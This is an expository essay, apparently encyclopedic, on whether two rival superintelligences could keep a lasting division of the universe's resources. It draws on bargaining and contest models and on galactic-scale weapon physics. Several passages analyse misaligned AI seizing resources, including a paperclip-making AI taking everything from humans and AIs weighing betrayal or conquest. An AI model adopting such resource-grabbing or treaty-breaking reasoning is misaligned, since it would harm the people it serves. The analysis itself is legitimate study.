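# Stability and enforcement of a resource split between rival superintelligences

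## What it means for a split to hold

A superintelligence is an artificial agent that far outperforms people at practically every intellectual task. Two of them with conflicting goals would want the same matter and energy for different ends. They could fight over these resources, divide them, or merge. In a split (or partition), each agent controls its own share and pursues its own goals there. In a merger, also called a value handshake, a single successor replaces both agents and pursues an agreed combination of their goals. No such pair of agents exists, so researchers study what they would do using models of bargaining and war, physical estimates, and the history of states, which only partly resemble superintelligences.

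Scott Alexander's essay *The Hour I First Believed* (2018) gives an example that contains all three options. Humans build an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, aliens in the Andromeda Galaxy build one that wants to turn it into thumbtacks, and the two expand until they meet. Alexander lists four drawbacks of fighting. Either side might be destroyed. Both would put resources into weapons instead of paperclips or thumbtacks. The winner might be left weak enough for a third party to destroy. And a losing superintelligence might have a scorched-earth option that nobody can foresee; his example is vacuum collapse, a hypothetical event that would destroy the universe. He adds that two agents this good at prediction might both know beforehand who would win, which would make fighting redundant.

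The essay came out on April Fools' Day, and Alexander marked it as speculation. It is one writer's reasoning, with no formal model behind it. The losses he lists are plausible, but he develops the peaceful options less fully. He mentions a treaty that gives each side half the universe, then prefers a merger weighted by each side's chance of victory (60-40 in his example), partly for efficiency and partly because the merged agent would be undivided when facing outsiders. He says the merger depends on trust between the two. A treaty also needs trust, and for longer, because after signing it the paperclip maker still wants the thumbtack maker's half and has the resources of half a universe to use in trying to take it.

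A split is stable if neither party would gain by breaking it at any later date. It is self-enforcing if each party would always prefer to keep it without an outside enforcer. An enforcer is an agent or mechanism, built by the parties or imposed on them, that prevents or punishes breaches. A split can therefore be stable without being self-enforcing, in which case it would last as long as its enforcer did.

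Whether a split holds depends largely on what the parties have divided. A split can cover present holdings, which are the stars and machines each side already controls. It can also cover the frontier, which is everything neither side has reached yet, and growth, which is the computers, factories and weapons each side goes on to make from its share. A treaty that divides only present holdings leaves both sides free to race for the frontier, and it doesn't settle whether the side that does more with its half may use its lead. Some kinds of cheating are also easier to hide than others. A party that seizes a star system from its neighbor can hardly hide it, at least from that neighbor, but it might hide growth past an agreed ceiling for a very long time.

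### The bargaining range

Whether a division is worth keeping depends on what each party could get by fighting instead. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) models this for states, and the same algebra applies to any two parties.

Let x be A's share of everything at stake, so that B gets 1 − x. If they fight, A wins with probability p and the winner takes all. War also reduces A's payoff by cA and B's by cB, both measured as shares of the total. A then expects p − cA from a war, and B expects 1 − p − cB. A prefers peace whenever x exceeds p − cA. B prefers peace whenever 1 − x exceeds 1 − p − cB, which means x is below p + cB. So both prefer peace for every x between p − cA and p + cB, which is called the bargaining range.

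If p = 0.6 and war costs each side 0.1, A expects 0.5 from war and B expects 0.3, with the remaining 0.2 destroyed by the fighting. The bargaining range for A's share runs from 0.5 to 0.7, a width equal to the sum of the two costs. A 60-40 split is in the middle of that range, with room on either side. Alexander's half-each treaty is at the lower edge. It gives A exactly what A expects from war, so the slightest improvement in A's prospects would lead it to fight. An equal division, like any other, has to fit the balance of power to be safe.

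The wider the range, the further a split can shift before one side prefers war. With costs of 0.01 each, the range shrinks to between 0.59 and 0.61. Fearon's cost terms measure the damage of war relative to the value of the prize, so if the prize is a galaxy, they could be small even for a war that would be ruinous by any human standard. A war that risked vacuum collapse would have higher costs and a wider range, because the collapse would destroy the prize as well.

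The two inputs can also vary. The costs depend partly on the offense-defense balance, which is how much an attacker must spend to take or destroy something relative to what the defender must spend to protect it. Conditions are defense-dominant when a defender can protect a holding by spending much less than an attacker would need to take it. p depends on how hard each side tries and on decisiveness, which is how strongly a small advantage in fighting effort translates into a larger share of the contested resources.

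Fearon proves that the range exists under three assumptions. First, there is one true probability of victory, even if the parties estimate it differently. Second, neither party is risk-seeking, so each likes a certain half at least as much as an even chance of everything. Third, the stakes can be divided finely enough that some feasible division falls inside the range. He thought these assumptions were not very demanding for states, whose leaders mostly want to keep what they have. The second assumption is less safe when the parties are artificial. A paperclip maker that values every paperclip equally is risk-neutral and fits the model. But an agent whose goal is worth little unless it controls nearly everything would choose the gamble over a certain half, and the idea of superintelligence doesn't rule out such an agent.

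### Why rational parties might still fight

If there is always a deal that beats war, then war between rational parties needs an explanation. Fearon admits three.

Private information is the most familiar reason that rivals fail to agree on a split. Suppose A puts its chance of winning a fight at 0.6, B puts its own at 0.65, and each expects losses from fighting equal to 0.1 of the resource. A will then accept no less than 0.5 of the resource and B no less than 0.55, which together exceed the whole. Sharing what they know should fix this, but each side bargains better if it looks stronger than it is, and may fight better if it hides what it has. Fearon's example is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders thought victory almost certain. The Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty, provided that Japan attacked at once. He had far better intelligence, and he knew how much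 a decade of reform had improved an army that few Europeans took seriously. Japan could not usefully share any of this, because the Russians had no reason to believe a boast, and revealing enough of the war plan to convince them might have ruined it.

A commitment problem occurs when a deal that both sides currently want fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither has reason to believe the other's promise not to shoot. Repeating the game does not help, because the victim of the first betrayal is dead and cannot punish it.

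In the same bargaining model, a first-strike advantage can narrow or eliminate the range of splits that hold. Suppose A's chance of winning rises from 0.6 to 0.65 if it strikes first and drops to 0.55 if it strikes second. A will then leave B alone only if A's share is above 0.55, and B will leave A alone only if A's share is below 0.65. This range is half as wide as before. If A's chance is instead 0.7 when it strikes first and 0.5 when it strikes second, no split holds. Both sides would still prefer a 60-40 peace to a war that they start simultaneously, but neither loses anything by trying a surprise attack at 60-40, and one of them gains by it at any other division. A deal can therefore be better than war for both sides without being self-enforcing. Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages have often eliminated the range completely, since the powers of 1914 had lived at peace for years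 with the same weapons. He thought it more likely that such advantages narrow the range and so make every other cause of war worse.

Commitment problems also arise when power shifts after the deal, and when the thing the parties divide is itself a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland to the Soviet Union, and the Winter War followed. Fearon argues that the Finns refused largely because they did not trust Stalin not to use the islands to press for more. Matter and energy are also sources of power, since a superintelligence can turn whatever it receives under a split into weapons.

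The remaining reason is a stake that cannot be divided, such as a throne. Fearon finds it the least convincing, because parties can usually compensate each other, take turns or draw lots. He notes that Mafia families have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* agrees, and argues that the other two causes, especially commitment problems, create a significant risk of pre-emptive war over AI. Goldstein (2025) applied the bargaining model to a war between humanity and AI of broadly human ability, and also focused on information failures and commitment problems. Indivisibility looks even less likely to cause war between two superintelligences, because raw matter can be divided very finely. Some goals, however, are hard to satisfy with a split. For example, an agent that wants no thumbtacks to exist anywhere gets little from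 a treaty that confines them to half the universe.

### What superintelligence would and would not fix

Better reasoning helps most with private information, though less than Alexander's remark about foreseeing the winner suggests. Fearon follows the economist John Harsanyi in holding that two fully rational agents with the same information must reach the same estimate. When human analysts disagree about the same facts, the cause is limited reasoning, which should be less of a problem for superintelligences. But even two excellent predictors can still disagree about how a war would go if one has a weapon that the other has never observed and cannot deduce.

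Revealing secrets safely is a separate ability, and some theorists think software agents could have it. Earlier work had shown how computer agents that can read one another might avoid failures of cooperation when they have no secrets. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023), DiGiovanni and Clifton pointed out that this work neglected agents with secrets, and they offered a framework that lets agents make disclosure conditional. That would apply directly to Japan's problem, since the only convincing evidence was too dangerous to hand over. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* is more guarded. It says that adopting such tools may be risky for an AI early on, while several systems are still competing for power, and that credible commitment and disclosure both run into basic computational limits. It adds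 that these tools cannot by themselves remove two other causes of conflict, failures to coordinate and preferences that favor conflict.

Prediction does not by itself solve a commitment problem. In Fearon's commitment cases, the parties have no secrets and understand each other's motives perfectly, but their situation still makes them mistrust each other. Foresight could even make matters worse, because a party that foresees a profitable betrayal ten thousand years from now has a reason to act on it today, whereas a more short-sighted party would have signed the agreement and benefited from the peace.

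The ability to make binding commitments would solve the problem, and AIs may be better at this than governments are, but it can also lead to conflict. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026), DiGiovanni described two agents that each commit to a bargaining program, a procedure that takes in information about the other's program and decides what to demand and what to do if talks fail. He assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that the agents have no private information in Fearon's sense, yet they can still end up in conflict. If one has committed to demanding 70 percent of the resource and the other insists on 50, each carries out its fallback, which may be war. DiGiovanni gets this result by dropping the usual assumption that the agents correctly anticipate each other's strategies. His model concerns how parties reach a split. Once they have reached one, the ability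 to make binding commitments should mostly help preserve it, provided that the commitment covers the whole future and the other side has some way of knowing it is real.

### Why "no ongoing verification" is a hard test

Verification is any way of checking what the other party does inside its own share, such as inspectors, sensors, or access to its code. In a split without ongoing verification, these checks end once the deal is done. Each party may still guard its own territory and will notice an attack on it, but it can no longer see the other party preparing one.

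As a result, the two agents will accumulate new secrets even after full disclosure. Suppose they told each other everything on the day they signed and agreed that p was 0.6. Each would go on doing research and building things out of the other's sight, and after enough time their estimates of p may again differ by more than the bargaining range can absorb. This worry fades only at technological maturity, when an agent has discovered nearly every useful technology and research no longer shifts power. Even then, a hidden stockpile could matter. Distance would also limit what the parties could check about each other, because of light lag, the delay in seeing and responding to distant events caused by the speed of light.

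Without inspection, surprise attacks also become the normal case. An inspected party that starts to arm can expect its rival to arm in reply, which removes much of the gain. An uninspected party can attack before its rival learns of the plan, so a split holds only if breaking it would leave the attacker worse off even with that surprise. A ceiling on growth is especially weak without inspection, since the injured party may never learn that anyone exceeded it.

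Even a small constant risk of a breach adds up over a long enough time. If the chance of a breach from any cause is always one in a thousand per century, the split has about a 37 percent chance of surviving for 100,000 years and practically no chance of surviving for a million. Superintelligences dividing up galaxies would presumably care about far longer spans. For the split to hold that long, the risk per century has to keep falling, and fast enough that the total risk stays small no matter how much time passes.

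## When guarding a share is cheaper than taking one

Without an enforcer, each party to a split keeps its share only if the other would lose too much by taking it. Economists call the lack of an enforcer anarchy, and *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2006) surveys their models of it. In these models, a party can use its resources to produce what it wants, seize what others hold, or defend what it already has, and it will use force whenever it gains by doing so. That assumption is too harsh for most people, but it fits an AI that only wants to make paperclips quite well.

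### The contest function

Most of the models start from a contest function, a formula that turns each side's fighting effort into its chance of winning. In the most common version, A's chance is

FA^m / (FA^m + FB^m)

where FA and FB are the efforts of A and B, and m is decisiveness. If A puts in twice as much effort as B, A's chance of winning is 57 percent when m is 0.4, 67 percent when m is 1, and 89 percent when m is 3. According to the economist Jack Hirshleifer, in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, one can read the result either as the probability of total victory or as the proportion of the prize that A wins. The same formula can therefore describe an all-out war or a slow contest over a border.

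Suppose two identical, risk-neutral parties contest a prize of 100, and each uses up its effort whether it wins or loses. Each will add effort until the last unit raises its expected winnings by one unit. When both spend the same amount F, an extra unit raises a party's chance of winning by m/(4F) and its expected winnings by 100 × m/(4F). Setting the latter equal to one gives F = 100 × m/4. At m = 0.4 each side spends 10, or 20 in total. At m = 1 each spends 25, and the total is half the value of the prize.

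Neither side gains from this effort, because the two efforts cancel and each side still has an even chance of winning. Both would be better off if they shared the prize equally and built no weapons. But in this model a disarmed split cannot last, because if either side has no weapons, the other can take the whole prize with even the smallest force.

That result depends on a formula in which only the ratio of efforts matters. Hirshleifer compared it with a version based on the difference between efforts, in which an unarmed party facing a rival with a single gun still has nearly an even chance. Under the difference version, a split between unarmed rivals can hold if weapons are ineffective enough. For a prize worth 100 units of effort, the first unit would have to raise the chance of victory by less than one percentage point. The difference version seems more realistic for small forces, since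 a single missile would not be enough to conquer a galaxy. Garfinkel and Skaperdas note that it often has no stable pair of effort levels, and economists use it less for that reason.

In a fuller model, the parties also produce what they fight over. Each starts with 100 units, splits them between weapons and production, and then contests the combined output. Each party puts a fraction m/(m + 1) of its resources into weapons, which is 29 units at m = 0.4 and 50 at m = 1. A richer party may gain nothing from its extra resources. If A starts with 120 units and B with 80, both still put 50 into weapons at m = 1, and each expects half of the 100 units they produce together. Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power. The poorer side gives up production more readily because most of what it can win is the other side's output.

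Being good at production can even be a handicap. If A and B start with equal resources but A is four times as productive, A gives up more output for each weapon it builds. At m = 1, B builds twice as many weapons as A and has a two-thirds chance of taking everything. But these results assume that the winner can use what the loser has made. A thumbtack maker has no use for paperclips except as metal, and it cannot recover energy that the paperclip maker has already burned. Two agents with such different goals would have more reason to fight over unused stars than over finished goods.

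### When a division lasts

*Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (Hirshleifer, 1995) models contestants who hold resources without a ruler. Each balances exploiting the resources it has against fighting to acquire or defend resources. Hirshleifer argued that such a system can be stable only if decisiveness is low enough that extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns, and each contestant's income stays above the minimum it needs to survive. The 2009 book version gives examples ranging from gold miners facing claim jumpers in California to male elephant seals fighting over females.

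A party's fighting effort has to come out of what it holds. If both parties devote the same fraction of their holdings to fighting, an advantage shrinks when decisiveness, m, is below one and grows when it is above one. Suppose that A holds 60 and B holds 40, and that the contest function sets their new shares after each round. At m = 0.5, A's share falls to about 55 in the first round and 53 in the second, and the two approach equality. At m = 2, A's share rises to 69, then 84, then 96. At m = 1, it stays at 60. Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, likewise puts the breakdown in Hirshleifer's model at a decisiveness above one, and describes it as abrupt.

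Low decisiveness keeps both parties in existence, but the border between them can still move. With m = 0.5, a 60-40 division persists only if the fraction of its holdings that A devotes to fighting is 1.5 times B's. A treaty that gave A 60 percent because A was stronger at signing would come under pressure if A later reduced that fraction.

Hirshleifer expected failed anarchy to become either hierarchy or what he called amorphy. Above the threshold, the calculation ends with a single owner, which is an extreme form of hierarchy. In amorphy, nobody holds territory. Contestants consume resources as they move, like fish in the open sea, where food is too mobile to be worth defending. Two superintelligences in this condition would strip each star system and leave, so they would have no split to maintain.

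The income condition looks easier for superintelligences to meet. In the fuller model at m = 1, each party has 50 units left after arming itself, so a party that needed 60 could not survive. But running even a very large mind presumably takes a tiny part of a galaxy's energy output. The condition might matter if the split were so uneven that the weaker party had to use nearly all its resources for defense.

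Hausken reached the opposite conclusion about decisiveness when he replaced Hirshleifer's single actors with groups that have a collective action problem, in which each member would rather leave the fighting to the others. Production and fighting can then coexist even when m is well above one, although the balance becomes easier to upset as m rises. Human states have this problem to some degree. A superintelligence whose parts all shared one goal would lack this source of stability, so Hirshleifer's less hopeful result would apply.

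### Walls and weapons

A contest function with only one kind of effort does not distinguish defense, such as a fortress, from offense, such as a missile. Grossman and Kim (1995) separated the two in *Swords or Plowshares?* and examined the possibility of a "nonaggressive equilibrium", in which nobody builds offensive weapons and every claim is fully secure. Economists can represent the difference between defense and offense by giving one side's effort more weight than the other's in the contest function.

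A small example with that kind of function shows what such an equilibrium requires. B holds 100 units and spends H of them on fortifications. A sees the fortifications and then spends G on weapons. Let θ be the effectiveness of a unit of weapons compared with a unit of fortifications, so that A captures a fraction θG/(H + θG) of B's holdings. A's first unit of weapons then captures about 100θ/H, and each further unit captures less than the one before. If H is at least 100θ, even the first unit captures no more than the unit A spent on it, so A can't gain by attacking and B is completely safe.

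If fortifications are ten times as effective as weapons, θ is 0.1 and B can secure its 100 units by spending 10. If they are only twice as effective, B must spend 50. Securing everything is still B's best choice at that point, but with any smaller advantage B would do better to build less and accept some losses. When weapons and fortifications are equally effective, A and B each spend 25 and A takes half, as in the symmetric contest at m = 1. In this example, a twofold advantage for the defender is enough to stop attacks, but B needs a much larger one to stop them without spending a large part of its share.

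Once verification ends, B has to spend more on its wall. Suppose B has spent 10 units because both parties knew θ was 0.1, and A's secret research then raises θ to 0.2. A's best attack now uses about 21 units and captures about 29, so A profits by attacking. B can guard against this only by building for the most effective weapons A might plausibly develop. B would also have to let A see the finished wall, or at least be sure A could infer its strength, because the wall can't deter A if A knows nothing about it.

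Destruction helps the defender if the attacker wants to use what it captures. If fighting ruins four-fifths of what A captures, B needs a wall of only 2 instead of 10. The prospect of such losses does not deter an attacker that wants B's holdings destroyed. Against that attacker, the resources needed to protect the holdings should be compared with the resources needed to destroy them.

The example also keeps θ the same no matter how much the parties invest. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe questioned that assumption in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), using simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit software flaws. In both, as the two sides invest more, the balance shifts first toward the attacker and later toward the defender.

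In an invented cyber example, a program has ten flaws. An attacker looks for flaws to exploit and a defender looks for flaws to repair, and each independently finds any given flaw with the same probability. If that probability is 10 percent, the attacker can expect to find 0.9 flaws that the defender has missed. At 50 percent the figure rises to 2.5, because the attacker finds more and the defender still misses half. It then falls to 0.9 at 90 percent and about 0.1 at 99 percent, because when both sides search thoroughly, the defender has repaired nearly everything the attacker finds.

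If this pattern carries over to superintelligences, heavy investment by both sides would favor a lasting split. Technological maturity would be the extreme case, because an attacker would have nothing left to discover first. But the pattern depends on the number of flaws being limited and on the defender being able to repair each one it finds. Some physical weapons might have no practical countermeasure even when both sides fully understand them. Reaching the level of investment that favors defense could also be dangerous, because two parties that sign an agreement early, while they are still learning, may first go through a period in which every new investment helps the attacker.

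### When taking is free

*Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) describes an economy in which weaker agents cannot defend what they hold. Everyone knows how the agents rank in strength, and a stronger agent can take anything from a weaker one without using up any resources. Agents cannot form coalitions. An equilibrium is a division in which no agent would like to take something from a weaker one. If the agents are dividing houses and each can use only one, the strongest picks its favorite, the second strongest picks from the rest, and so on. This division is stable and also efficient in the economist's sense that nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. The paper was partly meant to expose the rhetoric in standard economics, where similar theorems make markets look good.

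Piccione and Rubinstein's jungle model is peaceful because each agent can consume only a limited amount. They grant that without this limit the strongest agent gets all the resources. If A can use only 60 of 100 units of matter, a weaker B keeps the other 40 without spending anything on defense, and that split would last as long as A's appetite did not grow. They also mention that the limit can be read as a bound on how much an agent can protect. In that case, even an insatiable A might leave B some territory because A could not hold it.

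*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) applies the jungle model to a paperclip-making AI in a population of humans of different strengths. If the AI is stronger than every human and can always use more resources, it takes everything. Gans then considers an AI that starts with no strength and must use resources to gain it. The AI takes from the weakest humans first and uses the proceeds to overpower stronger ones. If each step yields more resources than the extra strength requires, it continues until nothing is left. A superintelligence facing one equal rival has no weaker targets to start with. It would have to build its whole advantage from its own share, unless it could seize the rival's outposts one at a time.

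The second half of Gans's argument is more hopeful. He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other, specialized AIs, and that gaining power takes an AI specialized in gaining power. Such a specialist would be stronger than the paperclip maker and have a different goal, so it would take the paperclip maker's resources too. The paperclip maker therefore faces the same control problem with the specialist that humans face with the paperclip maker, and it chooses not to build the specialist. If this held for both parties to a split, each would refrain from building a specialist that could conquer the other, and neither would need to check that the other had refrained.

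Gans says he cannot settle whether an AI could instead improve itself while keeping its original goals. If it could, the danger returns. Agents able to consider a merger would probably have this ability already, because if they can build a merged successor that both trust, each should also be able to build a loyal general. His argument therefore applies best to an early stage, before the parties can trust what they create.

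### The price of an armed peace

A split can last even while the parties waste much of the resource's value preparing to fight over it. In the symmetric contest at m = 1, they lose half the value of the prize this way, even if they never fight. Garfinkel and Skaperdas stress that arming is useful without open conflict, both as a deterrent and as a bargaining tool.

Those two uses can require very different amounts of arms. Skaperdas (2006), in *Bargaining versus Fighting*, examined how spending on enforcement, such as arming, changes what each side would get if talks failed, and found that the rule for dividing the prize has real economic effects. Suppose the parties reopen their treaty every century and divide everything according to their current strength. Each party can then gain territory by arming even in peacetime, so it has a reason to arm as if war were coming. If the division is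 final, extra weapons gain a party nothing unless it means to attack, and each side needs only enough to deter the other. A final split may therefore take fewer arms to guard than one under constant negotiation, although the lack of inspection increases the amount needed.

Political scientists have reached related conclusions about states. In Robert Powell's *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy* (1993), two states repeatedly divide their resources between arms and consumption, and peace lasts when each arms enough to make attack unattractive to the other. Fearon's *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018) has a model in which arms also influence how states settle disputes, which gives them a further reason to arm. In Andrew Coe's *Costly Peace*, arming is one of the costs that can make peace more expensive than war, so a party might attack just to stop paying them.

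For a split meant to last billions of years, the resources needed to maintain defenses probably matter more than those needed to build them. The contest models deduct the resources used for arms only once. That is nearly accurate for a durable barrier, but a garrison that needs constant power and replacement would draw on the same finite share every century, and even a modest rate of use would eventually exhaust it. The parties therefore have another reason to care about the form of defense as well as its strength.

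### How well the assumptions fit

Nobody knows what m would be in a war between superintelligences. In 2006, Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of contest functions for any kind of conflict. Levine and Mattozzi (2021) wrote in *Success in contests* that few general results about contests were known beyond the existence of equilibrium. The percentages above follow from the formulas, but they are not forecasts.

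There is some reason to fear that m would be high. In one derivation of the contest function, a higher m means that luck plays a smaller part in deciding the winner. A war between superintelligences might consist of an enormous number of engagements. If all of them contributed to one final outcome, luck would tend to average out and the stronger side would almost always win. But if each engagement decided only who held one star system, a party could lose many and still hold the rest. Superintelligences dividing territory would therefore benefit from keeping each holding able to defend itself, so that one defeat does not lead to the next.

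In the contest models, each side chooses its effort without seeing the other's choice, and in equilibrium neither can gain by secretly building more. But each side needs an accurate idea of the other's goals, costs and technology to work out how much the other will spend. That idea would go out of date as research continued in secret, and a mistake would lead to either wasted arms or an opening for attack.

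The basic models also leave out distance. In them, an attacker's force arrives instantly and at full strength, and the victim learns of the attack immediately. Between star systems, an attacker would have to carry its weapons on a long journey or build them along the way, and the defender could use that time to prepare if it saw the attack coming.

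## Attack and defense from one planet to separate galaxies

Distance helps a defender because an attacker has to move energy or matter across it and, because of light lag, aims at where the target used to be. In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) worked out how much protection this gives when each side controls a whole galaxy. He concluded that a prepared defender wins fairly clearly, but warned that he is not a physicist. Some of his numbers are wrong, though most of his argument still holds after correcting them.

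In his scenario the attacker holds the Andromeda galaxy and the defender holds the Milky Way, about 2.5 million light years away. The galaxies have roughly the same mass and number of stars. Both sides have reached technological maturity and can use their own galaxy's energy freely, but nothing travels faster than light. The attacker has lasers, very fast projectiles and invasion ships.

### Lasers

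A mature civilization could surround each star with a Dyson sphere, a shell of machines that captures the star's light, and turn some of that light into a beam. Millidge expects nearly all of the beam's energy to reach its target because intergalactic space is so empty. He estimates that beams from a whole galaxy, aimed at one spot, would have a combined power of about 10^35 watts. The defender would get no warning, since no signal could arrive before the beam. Inspectors might also have failed to recognize the weapon beforehand, because the same lasers could carry power between stars in peacetime.

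Millidge says such a beam could vaporize the Earth in 10 microseconds. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and retold the analysis in a 2026 video, says a few microseconds. Both times are too short, because pulling the Earth apart against its own gravity takes about 2.2 × 10^32 joules, which a 10^35-watt beam delivers in about 2 milliseconds. The mistake does not affect the argument, since the beam would still destroy the Earth.

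His estimate of the equipment needs a bigger correction. Millidge describes transmitters thousands of kilometers across that focus on a target of a few hundred kilometers. But light spreads as it travels, however good the optics. The smallest spot that a round transmitter can make has a radius of

r = 1.22λL/D

where λ is the wavelength, L is the distance and D is the width of the transmitter. With a wavelength of one micron, a transmitter 1,000 km wide in Andromeda would make a spot about 29 million km in radius in the Milky Way. To shrink the spot to 300 km, the transmitter would have to be about 0.6 AU wide (an AU, or astronomical unit, is the distance from the Earth to the Sun). Millidge's own figure for telescopes fits this law much better. He says that seeing details one kilometer across in Andromeda would take an instrument about 100 AU wide, and telescopes and lasers face the same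 limit.

A telescope can reach such a width with small dishes spaced far apart, but a laser transmitter has to be nearly solid, because otherwise most of its energy would land outside the central spot. A Dyson sphere the size of the Earth's orbit would be wider still, so the weapon remains possible, though it would take far more resources to build. Even a badly focused 1,000 km transmitter would be dangerous. If it could somehow handle the entire output of a star like the Sun, everything in its 29-million-km spot would receive about 100 times the intensity of sunlight on Earth.

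The laser's main weakness is its aim. Light from the Milky Way takes 2.5 million years to reach the attacker and the beam takes as long to return, so the attacker has to predict where each target will be after 5 million years. Stars are predictable over that time, as are the Dyson spheres around them and any machinery near the black hole at the galaxy's center, but a habitat with an engine can change course unpredictably. If it changes its speed by one meter per second, slower than walking pace, just after the light leaves, it will end up about 158 billion km from where the attacker expects it, ignoring gravity. Covering every place it could have reached would take about 280 quadrillion of the laser's 300 km spots.

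The defender should therefore keep moving. Millidge imagines a civilization that pulls the hydrogen out of stars (starlifting) and divides it among billions of habitats, which carry their own fuel and change course at random every few thousand years. He writes that attacking such a civilization would be "like trying to punch holes in a fog". The defender would treat anything tied to a star as expendable.

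He says that sweeping the fog of habitats with lasers would take more energy than the attacker could spare, but this depends on how tough the habitats are. Boiling away a centimeter or two of iron takes about a billion joules per square meter. A 10^35-watt beam would need about 220 million years to deliver that much to every part of a galactic disk 100,000 light years across. The attacker's stars could supply the energy thousands of times over, so a patient attacker might do it. Armor would make dispersal a much better defense. If each habitat sat behind ten meters of ice, the sweep would take more than 6 billion years, during which habitats could move into areas the beam had already covered and the defender could shoot back.

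Millidge also suggests sheltering fixed machinery from the enemy behind a black hole. That probably fails, because the black hole's gravity bends passing light and focuses some of it on the space behind.

### Projectiles and ships

A projectile moving at 90 percent of the speed of light (0.9c) needs no explosives, since each kilogram carries the energy of about 28 megatons of TNT. Unlike a beam, it can also observe its target and change course. In Millidge's scenario, each projectile surveys the defender's galaxy during the last ten thousand to hundred thousand years of its flight, selects a habitat, and steers toward it until impact. He thinks an attacker could launch trillions of them, each splitting into many small warheads near the end of its flight.

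The projectiles travel slower than light, so the defender may see them coming. At 0.9c the trip takes about 2.78 million years, while light from the launch takes 2.5 million. A defender who sees the launch therefore has at most about 280,000 years to prepare, slightly more than the 250,000 that Millidge and Wiblin both give. An attacker can cut the warning to about 25,000 years by launching at 0.99c, but this takes 4.7 times as much kinetic energy per kilogram.

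These are upper limits, because the attacker may be able to hide the launch among other activity in its galaxy. A cold, dark projectile first noticed 1,000 light years out gives the defender 111 years of warning at 0.9c and about ten at 0.99c. Millidge still expects the defender to detect the projectile in time more often than not, because hardly anything natural between the galaxies has that size and speed. The defender could also post sensors far outside its own galaxy and scatter dust along the likely approaches, which would damage an incoming projectile and light it up. He admits that none of this is guaranteed.

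Once the defender has found a projectile, it only has to deflect it. Suppose a defensive laser hits the projectile 4,000 seconds before impact, when it is about one light-hour away. A sideways push of 25 meters per second would make it miss by 100 km. The laser can supply that push by boiling material off one side, which takes perhaps a few hundred thousand joules per kilogram of projectile. The attacker used more than 10^17 joules per kilogram to get the projectile up to speed, hundreds of billions of times as much. Even if only a millionth of the laser's energy went into the push, the defender would still use far less energy than the attacker. The projectile can steer back, but only until its fuel runs out.

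The attacker's best response is to send more weapons than the defenses can handle. In Millidge's account of a sensible attack, the aggressor maps the other galaxy for millions of years, then sends projectiles from many angles, timed to arrive with the laser beams. It aims first at sensors and defensive lasers, so that later waves meet less resistance. But the projectiles have to leave long before the beams, so they could warn the defender of the laser attack. The attacker also has to keep firing without knowing what it has hit, because news of the first hits takes another 2.5 million years to get back. Spare sensors and cold, idle factories on obscure orbits would help the defender survive those years.

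Bombardment destroys territory without occupying it, so a conqueror eventually needs ships that can stop at their destination. To brake from 0.9c, a rocket with exhaust at the speed of light, the physical maximum, would need to start with 4.4 times its final mass. With exhaust at a tenth of that speed, it would need about 2.5 million times its final mass. Arriving at half the speed of light would reduce that ratio to about 240, but could give the defender up to 2.5 million years of warning. A magnetic sail could brake against thin gas without using fuel, though Millidge expects the drag to make it glow, much as exhaust would.

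The defender would thus see the fleet coming for thousands of years. When the fleet arrived, the defender's factories would be nearby and its own supplies would be millions of light years away. Millidge thinks ships would be useful only after bombardment has broken the defender's sensor network. Small self-replicating probes could then settle in the wreckage, multiply, and build lasers inside the defender's galaxy, where the lag is much shorter.

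With the numbers corrected, Millidge's main conclusions still hold. Fixed structures are very hard to protect, an attacker in another galaxy would struggle greatly to hit moving ones, and launching projectiles takes far more resources than deflecting them. His claim that lasers could be sharply focused with few resources does not hold, and correcting it favors the defender. Millidge concludes that a pure paperclip maker would leave its neighbors alone, because an invasion would use more energy than it captured and leave fewer paperclips. In Wiblin's retelling, the universe settles into a stable patchwork of galaxies with little reason for conquest.

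### The price of safety, and who would attack anyway

Defending itself mostly makes the defender less efficient, because it has to lift fuel out of its stars, move its habitats around and build spare copies of everything. Large minds lose the most efficiency, because spreading them out delays their internal signals. A signal crosses a computer the size of Jupiter in about half a second, but takes a year to cross a mind spread over a light year. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, note that a civilization can absorb such delays more easily if each part can pursue the goal locally than if every step needs an update from the whole. The delays would hardly affect a paperclip maker, but they would greatly slow an agent that wanted to think one enormous thought.

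A party also cannot wait for signs of trouble before it disperses, because the beam arrives without warning. Under a split without verification, both sides would have to be dispersed from the start, even if neither meant to attack.

Guards might need few resources. Sandberg and colleagues cite a result that a system has some chance of lasting forever despite accidents if it keeps adding backup copies at a slow, logarithmic rate. They mainly discuss civilizations that sleep until the universe is colder and computing takes less energy, leaving machines behind to protect their resources. The same machines could guard a border, which eases the worry that a permanent garrison would slowly use up the share it protects.

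Millidge allows some exceptions to his conclusion. A civilization that has kept its industry around its stars could lose most of it in a surprise attack. A young civilization still building its first galaxy-wide defenses would also be an easy target. The parties to a split may sign it long before either has spread out, so the border would have to survive a period in which his argument does not yet apply.

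The remaining exception is an attacker that wants to destroy what the other side has and doesn't care about gaining anything. It could keep up a siege indefinitely using what Millidge calls a small but nontrivial share of its energy. Sandberg and colleagues give the example of a civilization whose only aim is to reduce suffering and whose neighbor plans to create a lot of it. They suggest that a defender scorch whatever it is about to lose, but that would not deter an attacker that wants those things destroyed. Wiblin replies that negotiation might get this kind of attacker most of what it wants with far fewer resources, which is plausible if the two sides can trade.

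### Rivals at closer quarters

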